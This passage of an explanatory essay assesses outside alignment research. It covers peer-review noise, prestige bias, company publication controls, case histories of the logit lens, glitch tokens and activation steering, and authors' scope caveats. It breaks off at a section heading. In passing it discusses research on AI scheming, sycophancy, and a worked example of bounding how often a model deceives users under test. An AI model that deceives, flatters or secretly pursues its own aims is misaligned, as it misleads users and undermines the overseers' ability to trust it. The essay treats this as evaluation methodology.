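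The two analyses are compatible, because Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend up to 2025 in the final scores, which are the ones Huang used. Final scores agree more than initial ones because many reviewers raise low scores after the authors reply and the reviewers confer, but it is unclear whether this makes the decisions better. In 2021 the two NeurIPS committees' average scores were barely more correlated after discussion than before (0.586 against 0.575). Review may also improve the papers, but none of these studies measured that.

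Consistency is not enough either. *APRES* (2026), which describes a system for revising and evaluating papers, reports that committees of language models can be significantly more consistent than the human committees at NeurIPS. But Cortes and Lawrence pointed out that two committees would also be consistent if they judged papers by the number of references.

### The case for trusting an affiliation

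If peer review is this noisy, a reader might reasonably look at where the author works. Labs and universities choose their researchers from many applicants and often train them for years. Experienced experimenters have seen promising results turn out to be caused by bugs, so they know to check for bugs.

Colleagues may help even more. Camerer et al. found that other researchers' beliefs about which experiments would replicate were strongly related to which ones did. If peers can often spot a doubtful result, a researcher who shows a draft to several candid colleagues will probably hear about the problem before publication, while an independent researcher who posts on a forum may not hear about it.

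An institution also has a reputation to lose. A well-known lab publishes many papers, and an embarrassing mistake in one makes people doubt the rest, whereas someone who posts under a new pseudonym can abandon that name after a mistake.

Affiliation can be useful even if all of this works imperfectly. In the invented example of 100 forum posts, 63% of the posts that passed the quick check were sound when the base rate of sound posts was 30%, but only 31% were when it was 10%. If lab papers had the higher base rate and papers by unknown authors the lower one, a reader with time for only one paper would do much better to pick the lab's.

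It is much less certain that the base rates differ this much. Nosek and colleagues found little sign that the original team's experience and expertise affected whether a study replicated. *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers* (Wu, Yang and Uzzi, 2023) used a machine-learning model to estimate the chance of replication for 14,126 papers from six leading journals. The estimates were unrelated to the prestige of an author's university but were higher for authors with more publications and citations, so an individual's record may be a better guide than their employer's prestige.

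However, the model's estimates are not very reliable. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* (Mottelson and Kontogiorgos, 2023) found duplicate papers in the model's training data and showed that its predictions also tracked language style. The model may have partly learned to recognise how experienced authors write.

The bigger problem with using either study to dismiss affiliation is that all the papers had already been accepted by good journals. If reviewers are harder on authors from obscure institutions, those authors need better papers to get in, and the published papers could be equally reliable even if the submissions were not. Affiliation could therefore predict a lot about the reliability of unreviewed forum posts and almost nothing about that of journal articles. Neither study compared researchers at institutions with people who had no affiliation. In alignment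 research, these two groups seem likely to differ in reliability on average, but the size of the difference is unknown.

The reputation argument also depends on somebody finding the mistakes. Few people publish refutations in machine learning, so a lab can be wrong for a long time with little harm to its reputation. Psychologists whose papers failed to replicate presumably had training, colleagues and reputations too.

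### How reviewers respond to a name

Even if a name is good evidence, reviewers may give it too much weight. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, tested this with a finance paper by two of the group, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith has a Nobel prize in economics, and Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42 citations. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 people to review the paper. The main comparison used 313 reviews from people whose invitation named no author and whose manuscript showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither.

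| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

The penalty for being unknown was less clear in practice than the table suggests. When the invitation named Inoua, the people who agreed to review the paper judged it less harshly, and the disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, though Smith's advantage remained.

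Some of this could be sensible, because a reviewer can't see how carefully the authors handled their data, and a distinguished record is some evidence about that. But reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the paper's organisation, figures and tables more highly. They could judge these directly without relying on his Nobel prize, so at least part of the effect looks like a mistake.

Smith and Inoua worked at the same institute, so the experiment isolates the effect of personal fame. The best-known experiment on affiliation took place at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin explain in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (2017) that two reviewers of each paper could see the authors' names and employers (single-blind review) and two could not (double-blind review).

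Letting reviewers see the names on a paper multiplied its odds of a positive review by 1.58 if it came from a top university, 1.63 if it had a famous author and 2.10 if it came from a top company. A top company's paper with a 50% chance of a positive review from someone who couldn't see the names would have about a 68% chance with someone who could. The company effect was the largest, which is a reason to take particular care with papers from well-known AI developers.

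The comparison was imperfect because reviewers bid for the papers they wanted. Those who could see authors' names bid for 22% fewer papers and favoured those from top institutions, so they may have been assigned papers that suited them better. *The role of author identities in peer review* cites published concerns about the experiment's design and methods, but also lists several other studies that found a bias towards famous authors or top institutions.

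Not every experiment has had this result. Tomkins and colleagues summarise one by Rebecca Blank, who randomly assigned 1,498 submissions to the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review in the late 1980s. The type of review made little difference to authors at the top and bottom institutions, but those at middling institutions or outside academia did better when reviewers could see their names. An experiment across several disciplines found only weak evidence of status bias (*Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts*). According to *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review*, controlled experiments on the subject are few and their results can conflict.

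A notorious older study by Peters and Ceci is less informative than it looks. With the authors' permission, they resubmitted twelve published papers to the same journals under invented names and institutions. The journals recognised three as resubmissions and rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious methodological flaws. The study had no comparison group with the original names. Given how often the NeurIPS committees disagreed, new reviewers might have rejected several of the papers even under those names.

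Reviewers probably overrate famous authors and top institutions, but the evidence that they underrate unknown authors is more mixed. None of these experiments had an independent measure of which papers were correct, so they can't show exactly how much weight a name deserves. Hiding names avoids the question, but it doesn't always work. A user extracted and released the identities of many authors and reviewers during the reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference (ICLR, 2026). Forum posts usually show the author's name at the top.

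### What AI companies let their researchers publish

Affiliation with an AI company raises a further problem, because the company has a financial interest in what its researchers find. OpenAI's approval process discourages some projects and may also favour some conclusions. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that staff faced "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for discussing its downsides.

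Jacob Hilton, who worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, gave a milder account. He said he felt fairly well insulated from the commercial side and that there was still room for research with no obvious commercial use, though he suspected this would be harder now. These are a few people's recollections of one company, and the article includes no response from OpenAI. The accounts are reasonably consistent if the controls tightened around 2022, as Transformer reports.

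Selective approval is hard to detect from published papers. Suppose a company tries a safety method on ten models and it works on eight. If the company approves only a paper about those eight, every number in it may be correct and an independent team may replicate all of it, but readers would not learn about the two failures from the paper. Training and careful colleagues make the published results more reliable, but they don't fill in the results that were left out.

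The bias can also favour alarming results. Transformer argues that AI companies benefit from warning about catastrophic risks because they can present themselves as the responsible people to build the technology. Outside researchers have biases too. The same article quotes researchers who worry that work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, comes mostly from a close-knit community that already expects dangerous AI. Members of that community may read too much into ambiguous behaviour, whoever employs them.

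A company could address much of the concern about missing results by publicly registering its tests before running them, as the Open Science Collaboration's teams did. Readers could then ask what happened to any registered test that never appeared in a paper.

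## How has outside alignment research held up?

No project seems to have repeated the work in a random sample of alignment forum posts, as psychologists have done with journal articles, so the best evidence is the history of individual results that others later tested. Three well-known ones began as forum posts: a way of reading a language model's half-finished predictions, a set of strings that ChatGPT could not repeat, and a way of steering a model by changing its internal activity. Researchers still use or study all three, although later work has scaled back some of the original conclusions and hopes.

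### The logit lens

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that each add to the vector. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed "unembedding" matrix. This gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the scores into probabilities.

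In 2020 a blogger who uses the name nostalgebraist tried taking that last step early. The largest version of GPT-2, then a recent OpenAI model, has 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), nostalgebraist took vectors from the middle of the stack and decoded them as if they had come from the end:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

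Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, "norm" is the rescaling the model applies before its final step, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities.

The decoded words mostly made sense. Partway through the model, the top guesses for the word after "GPT-3, an" included "enormous" and "massive". The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, but later guesses were usually at least the right part of speech. By the middle layers, the model's eventual answer often ranked near the top.

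The post names no employer or funder. It links to a notebook in which anyone can repeat the analysis, and people soon tried it on other models. nostalgebraist also tried the lens on GPT-Neo, a family of models, and found in 2021 that it extracted little useful information from them.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, identified two reasons the logit lens can fail. The team came from two nonprofits, EleutherAI and FAR AI, and three universities. Each layer adds an update to the vector, so that $h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$, and the logit lens in effect sets all the remaining updates to zero. If the later layers add roughly the same update to every vector, the lens omits it every time. Layers can also store the same information in different directions, and the final matrix then decodes the earlier layers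 incorrectly.

Belrose and colleagues measured the resulting bias by averaging the lens's probability for each token over a lot of text and comparing that with the model's own average. The gap was 4 to 5 bits at most layers in one GPT-Neo model. The same gap between the final outputs of a small Pythia model and a much larger Pythia model was only 0.0068 bits.

Their correction, the tuned lens, learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer, which translate that layer's vectors into the form the final step expects:

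$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until the decoded prediction is as close as possible to the model's final one. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better in every comparison.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a problem with the tuned lens. If a prompt asks for the currency of the country whose capital is Tokyo, a researcher might want to see whether "Japan" appears inside the model before "yen" does. But the tuned lens is trained to predict the final answer, so it tends to skip "Japan" and give "yen".

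In July 2026 Anthropic published a third version, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Instead of learning a translation, it measures how a tiny change in a layer's vector would change the final-layer vectors at the same position $t$ and at later positions $t'$. It averages this effect over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{JLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

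If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the method is exactly the logit lens. The Anthropic researchers call their method "a principled refinement" of the logit lens.

Anthropic also asked for a public review. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the reviewer reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and agreed that the J-lens was better than the logit lens. However, most of the J-lens's measured lead came from including words that the model might produce later. Versions that looked only at the next word were just slightly better than the logit lens.

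A forum post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports the opposite result on much smaller models. The logit lens outperformed the J-lens at all 11 layers compared in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, and five further tests, including one with more data, didn't change the outcome. Both results could be right, because the J-lens may help only in models large enough to do several steps of reasoning internally. Either way, the logit lens, which dates from 2020, was still competitive six years later.

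Researchers now often use the two together. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, decodes the same vectors with both. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) lists findings from this kind of decoding, including that multilingual models pass through an English-like stage before producing another language. All the lenses still work mainly on single tokens, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, so they can miss ideas that take several tokens to express.

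### A conclusion that did not hold up

nostalgebraist also drew a conclusion about how GPT models work, and it has done much worse than the method. Seen through the lens, the early layers "almost never look like the input". nostalgebraist inferred that the model does not keep the input around, but immediately converts it into something like a prediction and then refines that.

Two readers, Gurkenglas and algon33, questioned this in the comments. The plots showed how far each layer was from the output, and the readers suggested measuring the distance from the input as well. When nostalgebraist did so, there was still a jump after the first layer, but it was far smaller. Input tokens often stayed in the top few hundred or few thousand of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, and some were preserved much better than others. nostalgebraist added these results to the post.

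Belrose and colleagues narrowed the claim further. In two other models, BLOOM and a small version of OPT, the lens's top guess was often the input token itself in more than half of the layers. The claim was wrong about language models in general, and even for GPT-2 it needed the qualifications in the addendum.

The inference was weak from the start. In one of nostalgebraist's own examples, GPT-2 correctly repeats the word "plasma" from earlier in the text, although the lens hardly shows the word until the last layers. The information must have been in the earlier layers in a form that the lens could not decode. A method that reads only part of a vector can detect information, but its failure to do so is poor evidence that the information is absent.

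The bias also makes it risky to treat the lens, as nostalgebraist did, as a record of what the model "believes" at each layer. Belrose and colleagues pointed out that a rational person's beliefs should not change in a predictable direction. If the lens always gives certain tokens too little probability at a given layer, anyone who knows this can bet on those tokens and win on average. Some of the apparent change from layer to layer is therefore the lens's error shrinking.

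### Glitch tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins found the result they reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023) by accident during two months at MATS, then called SERI-MATS. As fellows, they had more support than someone working alone.

The researchers had set out to build a method for finding prompts that make a model produce a chosen word. A commenter pointed to academic work from 2019 that had used a similar search, so this part was less new than they may have thought. Along the way, they grouped GPT's tokens by their embeddings, the vectors that a model learns for each token. They expected the token nearest the centre of each group to be a typical member, but they kept getting the same few strange strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan".

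They first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the smallest embeddings. Many were among the closest to the average embedding for the whole vocabulary. An internet search explained little, so they asked ChatGPT, which repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute".

They then tested the vocabulary systematically by asking a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. This left a few thousand suspect tokens, which they narrowed to 374 by asking ChatGPT to repeat them in lists of 50. About 241 of these were only fragments of familiar words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website". The other 133 or so produced evasions, unrelated words, insults or ominous remarks.

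Rumbelow and Watkins offered a "possible, partial explanation". The list of tokens came from text scraped from the web, including usernames, game logs and the inner workings of online shops, while the text used to train the models was more carefully selected. Some strings were common enough in the scraped text to become tokens but hardly appeared in training, so the models never learned what to do with them. OpenAI's training data was not public, so they couldn't check this. By 14 February 2023 ChatGPT appeared to have been patched, and nobody could reproduce the original demonstration on it.

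Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, tested the explanation on a wide range of models whose weights are public. They worked at Cohere, an AI developer, so the outside result got its most thorough check from institutional researchers. They looked for tokens that seemed under-trained, using one of two signs:

- Some models keep separate tables of vectors for reading tokens and for producing them. If a token never appears in training, its reading vector usually shrinks towards zero or stays at a small starting value, so Land and Bartolo looked for small vectors.
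- Other models use one table for both. There, Land and Bartolo averaged the vectors of tokens known to be unused, $u_{\text{ref}}$, and measured how far each token's vector $E_i$ pointed away from that average:

$$d_i = 1 - \frac{E_i \cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\|E_i\|\,\|u_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

A distance near zero suggests an under-trained token. Rumbelow and Watkins had also looked for small vectors at first. They seem to have tested this on the smallest GPT-2, which uses a single table, so they may have abandoned a good idea because they tried it on the wrong kind of model.

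Land and Bartolo then took the most suspicious 2% of tokens in each model and prompted the model to repeat them. They counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1% on every prompt. OLMo's training data is public, so they could compare their signs with how often each token occurred in it, and the two were strongly correlated. They confirmed 175 tokens from OLMo's top 2% and 191 when they tested nearly its whole vocabulary, so testing only the top 2% missed few.

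A comparison of two models with nearly the same token list also fits the explanation. GPT-NeoX's developers built the list from the data they trained the model on, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens. OLMo's developers reused the list with different training data, and OLMo had more than 170.

Land and Bartolo found that 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary was severely under-trained in most models. They confirmed that " SolidGoldMagikarp" was under-trained in two models that reused GPT-2's token list, but did not confirm it in GPT-2. Their test was strict and may have missed some cases.

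GlitchHunter, one later detection method, searches for dense clusters of odd embeddings, a pattern Rumbelow and Watkins had already noticed. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) reports that GlitchHunter's developers examined 182,517 tokens in seven models.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem persists in current models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. In one example, a model described the icon library "fortawesome" as a game about building forts. The paper classes 11.86% of the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B as glitch tokens. This doesn't mean that the problem has grown at least tenfold since 2024, because the paper's definition includes any token that the model cannot repeat, spell or count the letters of, and a model can use a word well and still miscount its letters. The proposed repair, which replaces a glitch token with smaller, ordinary tokens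 that spell the same string, fixed 85% of the glitch tokens in ten models.

### Activation addition

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), which introduced activation addition, was only partly outside research, because it lists one of its seven authors at the University of Bristol and another at Anthropic. Of the other five, two were independent researchers, including the lead author, Alexander Turner, and one each was at MATS, Arb Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The result first appeared on the Alignment Forum and then as a preprint.

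The method starts with two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The researcher runs the model on each, records the vectors at a chosen layer $\ell$, and subtracts one from the other to get a steering vector. When the model later processes a user's prompt, the researcher adds the steering vector at the same layer, multiplied by a strength $c$:

$$h_A^\ell = h_+^\ell - h_-^\ell, \qquad h^\ell \leftarrow h^\ell + c\,h_A^\ell$$

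The model then runs as usual, with its weights unchanged. In the best-known example, GPT-2 normally continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the love vector added, it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

Turner and colleagues also tested the method more systematically. A wedding vector, added at the best layer, made GPT-2-XL mention weddings in over 90% of its outputs, compared with about 2% without it. Steering lowered the average toxicity score of OPT's text from 0.134 to 0.112 but made the text less fluent. On the newer LLaMA-3, toxicity fell only from 0.114 to 0.108.

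They hoped that steering would be more reliable than prompting, which means asking the model for what one wants. In their toxicity comparison, prompting raised OPT's toxicity score to 0.200 and made the text far less fluent. That was a weak test of prompting, because OPT was a text predictor that had not been trained to follow instructions.

In 2025, Stanford researchers released AxBench, a benchmark that compares steering with prompting on instruction-following models. Prompting outperformed all the steering methods tested, including one that subtracts average activations much as activation addition does. Steering also works much better on some inputs than on others, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) looks for geometric properties that predict when it will fail.

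A similar question about comparisons came up in the forum discussion of *Steering Llama 2 with contrastive activation additions*, which applied a related method to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Turner was impressed that steering had reduced sycophancy more than Meta's own training had. Another participant asked how he knew that training couldn't do the same, since Meta might never have tried to train sycophancy out. A fair test would give both methods the same data.

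The basic finding has held up. Adding a vector to a model's activations does change what the model writes, often in the intended direction. Steering also takes little compute and usually needs less data than retraining. So far it has not been more dependable than a well-written prompt, despite hopes that it would be.

### Is the community too insular?

Some researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. Transformer reports that these researchers blame a lack of engagement with mainstream academic venues.

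The case histories give this complaint some support. The academics who first had the idea for the logit lens seem to have lost some of the credit. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post pointed out that a paper about BERT, an earlier language model from Google, had described essentially the same technique a few months before. Yet Belrose and colleagues credit the post with introducing the logit lens, and a tutorial by Bau Lab, an academic research group, calls an "anonymous blog post" the first attempt to interpret a GPT-like model.

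Turner and colleagues did better, discussing earlier researchers who had found steering vectors by a slower search and others who had steered image generators by adding a direction for "smile". They also mention a team that independently developed a similar method for making models more truthful. Inventing a method twice wastes some effort, but it also provides a little extra evidence for the method if both teams find that it works.

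Insularity also affects who reads the work. David Krueger, the machine-learning professor who asked researchers why they avoided academic venues, has written that unsupported claims on LessWrong lead some established academics to dismiss its users as confident beginners. If those academics stop reading, forum authors lose some of the people best able to find their mistakes.

A close community may also concentrate on too few ideas. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour through its internal workings) "misguided". He attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers close to them. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics in the field, wrote in 2024 that academics also have reasons to join in, because students need advisers and funders need people to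 fund.

The sharpest criticism concerns research on scheming. A 2025 paper quoted by Transformer compares it with attempts about fifty years ago to teach apes language. Several teams had reported that their animals could combine signs into something like sentences. Herbert Terrace, who led one of the projects, later studied recordings of his chimpanzee and concluded that it had mostly been imitating its trainers. The 2025 paper warns that a close-knit group of safety researchers could over-interpret AI models in the same way. It calls for stronger evidence because it takes the danger of scheming seriously.

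Work on glitch tokens shows that outside researchers can avoid this mistake. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked GPT-3 to repeat " petertodd", it spelled out that nothing is fair in this world of madness. They enjoyed the strangeness in their post, but they attributed it to a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model, rather than to something sinister in the model. Land and Bartolo later confirmed that explanation.

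Defenders of the forums reply that conferences are slow, and that people who expect human-level AI within a few years may feel they can't wait. Peer review in machine learning also works poorly. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and enough of them have used ChatGPT to do their reviews that ICML, one of the main conferences, publicly condemned the practice. Mainstream researchers avoid the delays too. Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it starts. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum also offer quick, detailed discussion that traditional venues rarely match.

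These are good reasons to post early, and the comments under nostalgebraist's post support the last one. But none of these reasons excuses not looking for earlier work, which might take an afternoon. Commenters also can't require an author to change anything. nostalgebraist chose to add the correction, but another author could have left the post as it was.

### Why these cases give no success rate

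The main finding survived in all three cases, but these cases don't show that outside alignment research mostly holds up, because the sample has survivorship bias. People remember these posts because they turned out to be useful. Other posts probably contain equally confident claims that failed the first time somebody tried them, or that nobody ever tried, and those posts are much harder to find.

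Suppose a forum has published 1,000 posts with testable claims, and 50 became well known, of which 40 (80%) were right. If 100 of the other 950 were right, the success rate for the whole forum is 14%. If 600 were right, it is 64%. Studying the well-known posts more closely would not show which of these rates is correct.

Besides hiding failures, the bias may also hide a sound post by an unknown author if nobody with the time to test it reads it. Glitch tokens were easier to notice because they were funny and people could try them in ChatGPT within a minute.

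All three results were also easy for other people to check, so the fact that they held up is only weak evidence that the forums' more speculative arguments, even the famous ones, are sound.

Calculating a real success rate would require a random sample. The 2,138 Alignment Forum posts that Kirchner and colleagues collected up to early 2022 would be a reasonable place to start. Someone could draw a hundred at random, pick out the testable claims and test them, including those that nobody has mentioned since. Many of the posts probably contain no claim that an experiment could settle, and it would be useful to know how many.

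## How do authors' own scope caveats work?

Anyone testing a random sample of forum posts would first have to decide what each post claims. When nostalgebraist concluded that GPT models soon discard their input, one sentence saying which models this covered would have helped later readers know what to test.

A scope caveat is an author's own statement of where a result applies and what it does not show. Writing one requires no compute, employer or reputation, so outside authors can do it as easily as anyone else. However, authors can only state the limits they know about. They sometimes ignore their own caveats when they write the title, and other people often leave them out when they describe the result.

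### What caveats are about

The author of the lie detector with 95% accuracy might need several caveats:

| What the caveat limits | Example |
|---|---|
| Models and data | I tested one model, on true-or-false questions about geography. |
| Measure | I counted only false statements as lies, so I missed answers that were true but misleading. |
| Cause | The detector's score rises when the model lies, but it may be responding to the length of the answer. |
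| Confidence and effort | I spent two weekends on this, and I'd put the chance that it works on larger models at 60%. |

Caveats about causation are often too vague to use. *Methods and their limitations*, a post on the health economics blog The Incidental Economist, criticises researchers who looked only for statements that "causality cannot be inferred". All causal inferences rely on assumptions, so a better caveat states those assumptions and anything that threatens them. For example, the lie detector's author could write that the score tracks lying only if true and false answers are about equally long. Readers could then check this by measuring the answers.

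Caveats about confidence and effort are common on LessWrong, where many authors open with a line headed "epistemic status", such as "speculative, written in an afternoon". In *Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser of the Open Philanthropy Project asked writers to give more detail by indicating how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it. That support might be careful study of papers the writer is qualified to assess, or a vague impression from conversations.

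His own reports include good examples. In one on insomnia, he wrote that he had found about 70 systematic reviews and thought the list was fairly complete. He specified in a footnote that he was 70% confident he had missed fewer than five reviews of a type he defined. Elsewhere he introduced a claim with "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", and warned that some cost estimates came from vague memories and might be wrong by a factor of ten. In a report on consciousness, he told readers that he had accepted its four key assumptions before he started, so they shouldn't treat those as findings.

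A reader who has never heard of the author can't tell whether "70% confident" means much. Muehlhauser accepted this, and said the point was to be clear about the claim, not to ask readers to trust his calibration. But once an author has made a few dozen precise forecasts, anyone can check whether about 70% of the 70% forecasts came true, which gives even an author with no institution behind them a track record. A single label at the top of a long post is much less useful, because the reader doesn't know which claims are speculative.

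### Constraints on generality

Psychologists usually describe the people they tested, such as students at one university. Most want to generalize to a wider group, but they rarely specify whether that group is students in general, adults or everyone. In *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) proposed that every empirical paper should include a statement that names the target population and gives reasons, based on direct evidence or theory, for thinking the sample represents it. The statement also covers the materials, the procedure and the historical moment, since a study of political attitudes might have different results just before an election.

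One of their examples concerns bridge players. Simons had found that players at a bridge club expected to do better than they did, although they remembered their past scores accurately. The sample statement extends this finding to other games in which people regularly face the same opponents, with the caveat that it might hold only for games that mix skill with luck. A direct replication would use players ranging from near-novice to expert who meet at least weekly and can't see each other's predictions. The statement ends with a standard sentence in which the authors say they have no reason to think the result depends on anything else.

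The standard sentence commits the authors, who can't easily blame something they never mentioned if the next bridge club gives a different result. A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *“The Generalizability Crisis” in the human sciences*, complains that authors tend to "suddenly remember" the conditions on their finding once somebody fails to replicate it. In a follow-up comment, *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018), Simons, Shoda and Lindsay argued that people often cannot settle afterwards whether a replication was close enough to count. Authors who name all adults as their target population have accepted in advance that any sample of adults is a fair test.

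The same problem comes up in alignment research, with models in place of people. The J-lens's poor results on GPT-2, for example, count against the method only if its developers meant it to work on models that small. For the lie detector, a statement might read:

> We expect this to work on open-weight chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, for questions whose answers the model knows. A direct replication can use any such model and any set of factual questions with true and false answers of similar length. We do not expect it to work on models trained to hide their lies. We have no reason to believe the results depend on other features of the models, questions or procedure.

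The statement should also include the date. Developers replace their models every few months, sometimes under the same product name, so "the current version of ChatGPT" will soon refer to a different model.

An author could abuse a scope caveat by limiting the claim to a tiny population. If the detector's author claims only that it worked on these questions and this model, others can't contradict the claim but have little reason to use the detector. Simons and colleagues left editors to judge whether the narrowed claim was still important enough to publish. Forums have no such editors, but readers can apply the same standard.

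Simons and colleagues supported scope statements with reasoning and worked examples, but did not test whether papers that include them replicate more often. A scope statement makes clear which experiments could show that a result fails to generalise, but it is not evidence that the result generalises.

### What a hundred clean prompts show

Suppose an author gives one model with 8 billion parameters 100 prompts that tempt it to deceive the user, and marks none of its answers as deceptive. Let $p$ be the share of all such prompts on which the model would deceive. If the 100 prompts are independent random draws, the chance of seeing no deception at all is $(1-p)^{100}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that would make such a clean result only 5% likely:

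$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.0295$$

The model could therefore deceive on almost 3% of such prompts and still have a reasonable chance of passing the test. For any clean run of $n$ prompts, the bound is roughly $3/n$, so it would take about 3,000 clean prompts to bring it down to 0.1%. If users sent a million similar prompts a day, a 3% rate would mean 30,000 deceptive answers.

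Even the 3% depends on several conditions:

- The prompts have to be independent. If the author wrote ten scenarios and reworded each one ten times, and the wording makes no difference to the model, there are really only ten prompts. The bound is then 26%.
- The author has to recognise deception. If whoever marks the answers notices only 60% of the deceptive ones, the bound rises to 4.9%.
- The bound covers only the kind of prompt in the test. If all 100 prompts were about selling used cars, it doesn't cover a model that is hiding a mistake in its own code.

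The test also gives no useful bound for other models. Even if the author had picked this model at random from all existing ones, and the test had shown for certain that it never deceives, up to 95% of models could still be deceptive. This is the upper bound that the same formula gives for a sample of one model, $1 - 0.05 = 95\%$. In practice, people choose models because they are cheap, familiar or easy to run, so even that bound doesn't apply.

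An author who ignored all this might write the following abstract under the title *Language Models Do Not Deceive Their Users*:

> Deception is a central concern about advanced AI. We show that language models remain honest under pressure. In a rigorous evaluation we found no deception, which demonstrates that honesty training works.

An abstract that matched the evidence would need a new title, such as *No Deceptive Answers from One 8-Billion-Parameter Model on 100 Sales Prompts*:

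> We tested one 8-billion-parameter chat model on 100 prompts drawn at random from a set of 5,000. In each prompt, the model could make a sale by misleading the buyer. Two of us read the answers and marked none as deceptive. If we missed nothing, the model deceives on less than about 3% of the prompts in the set (95% confidence). We did not test other models or other kinds of prompt. We also did not test the same model without its honesty training, so we do not know whether the training is why we found no deception.

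The new version is narrower, but it contains no "may" or "might", because the author has evidence for each sentence. Adding those words to the original would not have fixed it, because "Language models may not deceive their users" is still a claim about language models in general, and the author tested only one.

### Caveats that only protect the author

Suppose the author keeps the original title and abstract, but adds near the end that the findings may not generalise to other models. Most readers won't get that far, and will come away believing that language models don't deceive people. If someone later finds a model that does, the author can use the caveat as a defence, even though the title and abstract still make the broad claim.

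A reader can check whether a caveat limits a paper's claims in a minute or two by comparing it with the title, abstract and conclusions. If the author still asserts in those places what the caveat takes back, the caveat has not limited the paper's claims.

ter Riet, Chesley and colleagues (2013), in *All That Glitters Isn't Gold*, made a similar comparison for 300 biomedical papers from 30 journals. Of the 219 papers whose authors acknowledged limitations, 183 (84%) did not temper their conclusions because of them. Not all of these were shields. Some limitations are too small to matter, and others would make the real effect larger than the reported one. But only 16 of the 300 papers mentioned a limitation in the abstract, so a person who read just the abstracts would have missed nearly all of them.

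Wording can also soften a caveat so much that readers barely notice it. Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Us?*, used language models to label the contents of 16,067 "Limitations" sections from two conferences on natural language processing, ACL and EMNLP. They describe a "soft landing", in which authors follow a limitation with plans for future work or a reason why it was unavoidable. Excluding cases where another limitation came next, future work followed a limitation 40% of the time, compared with 33% if the order had been random. The difference is modest and does not show what the authors intended. Some authors used the space better by explaining what they had done to reduce the problem.

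The labels included no limitation for 90 papers from 2025, 1.4% of that year's total. When the researchers checked, they found sections that presented limitations only as future work. An author might propose expanding beyond two datasets in the future without stating that the study covered only those two.

In a forum post, an author can use a caveat as a shield by putting "epistemic status: speculative" at the top and then arguing for 3,000 words without another sign of doubt. Long lists of caveats can be just as unhelpful, because the serious one gets lost among the trivial ones. *REAL ML* (2022), a guide to writing about limitations in machine learning, advises authors who are short of space to focus on the limitations that most affect the validity of their findings.

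### How often authors admit limits

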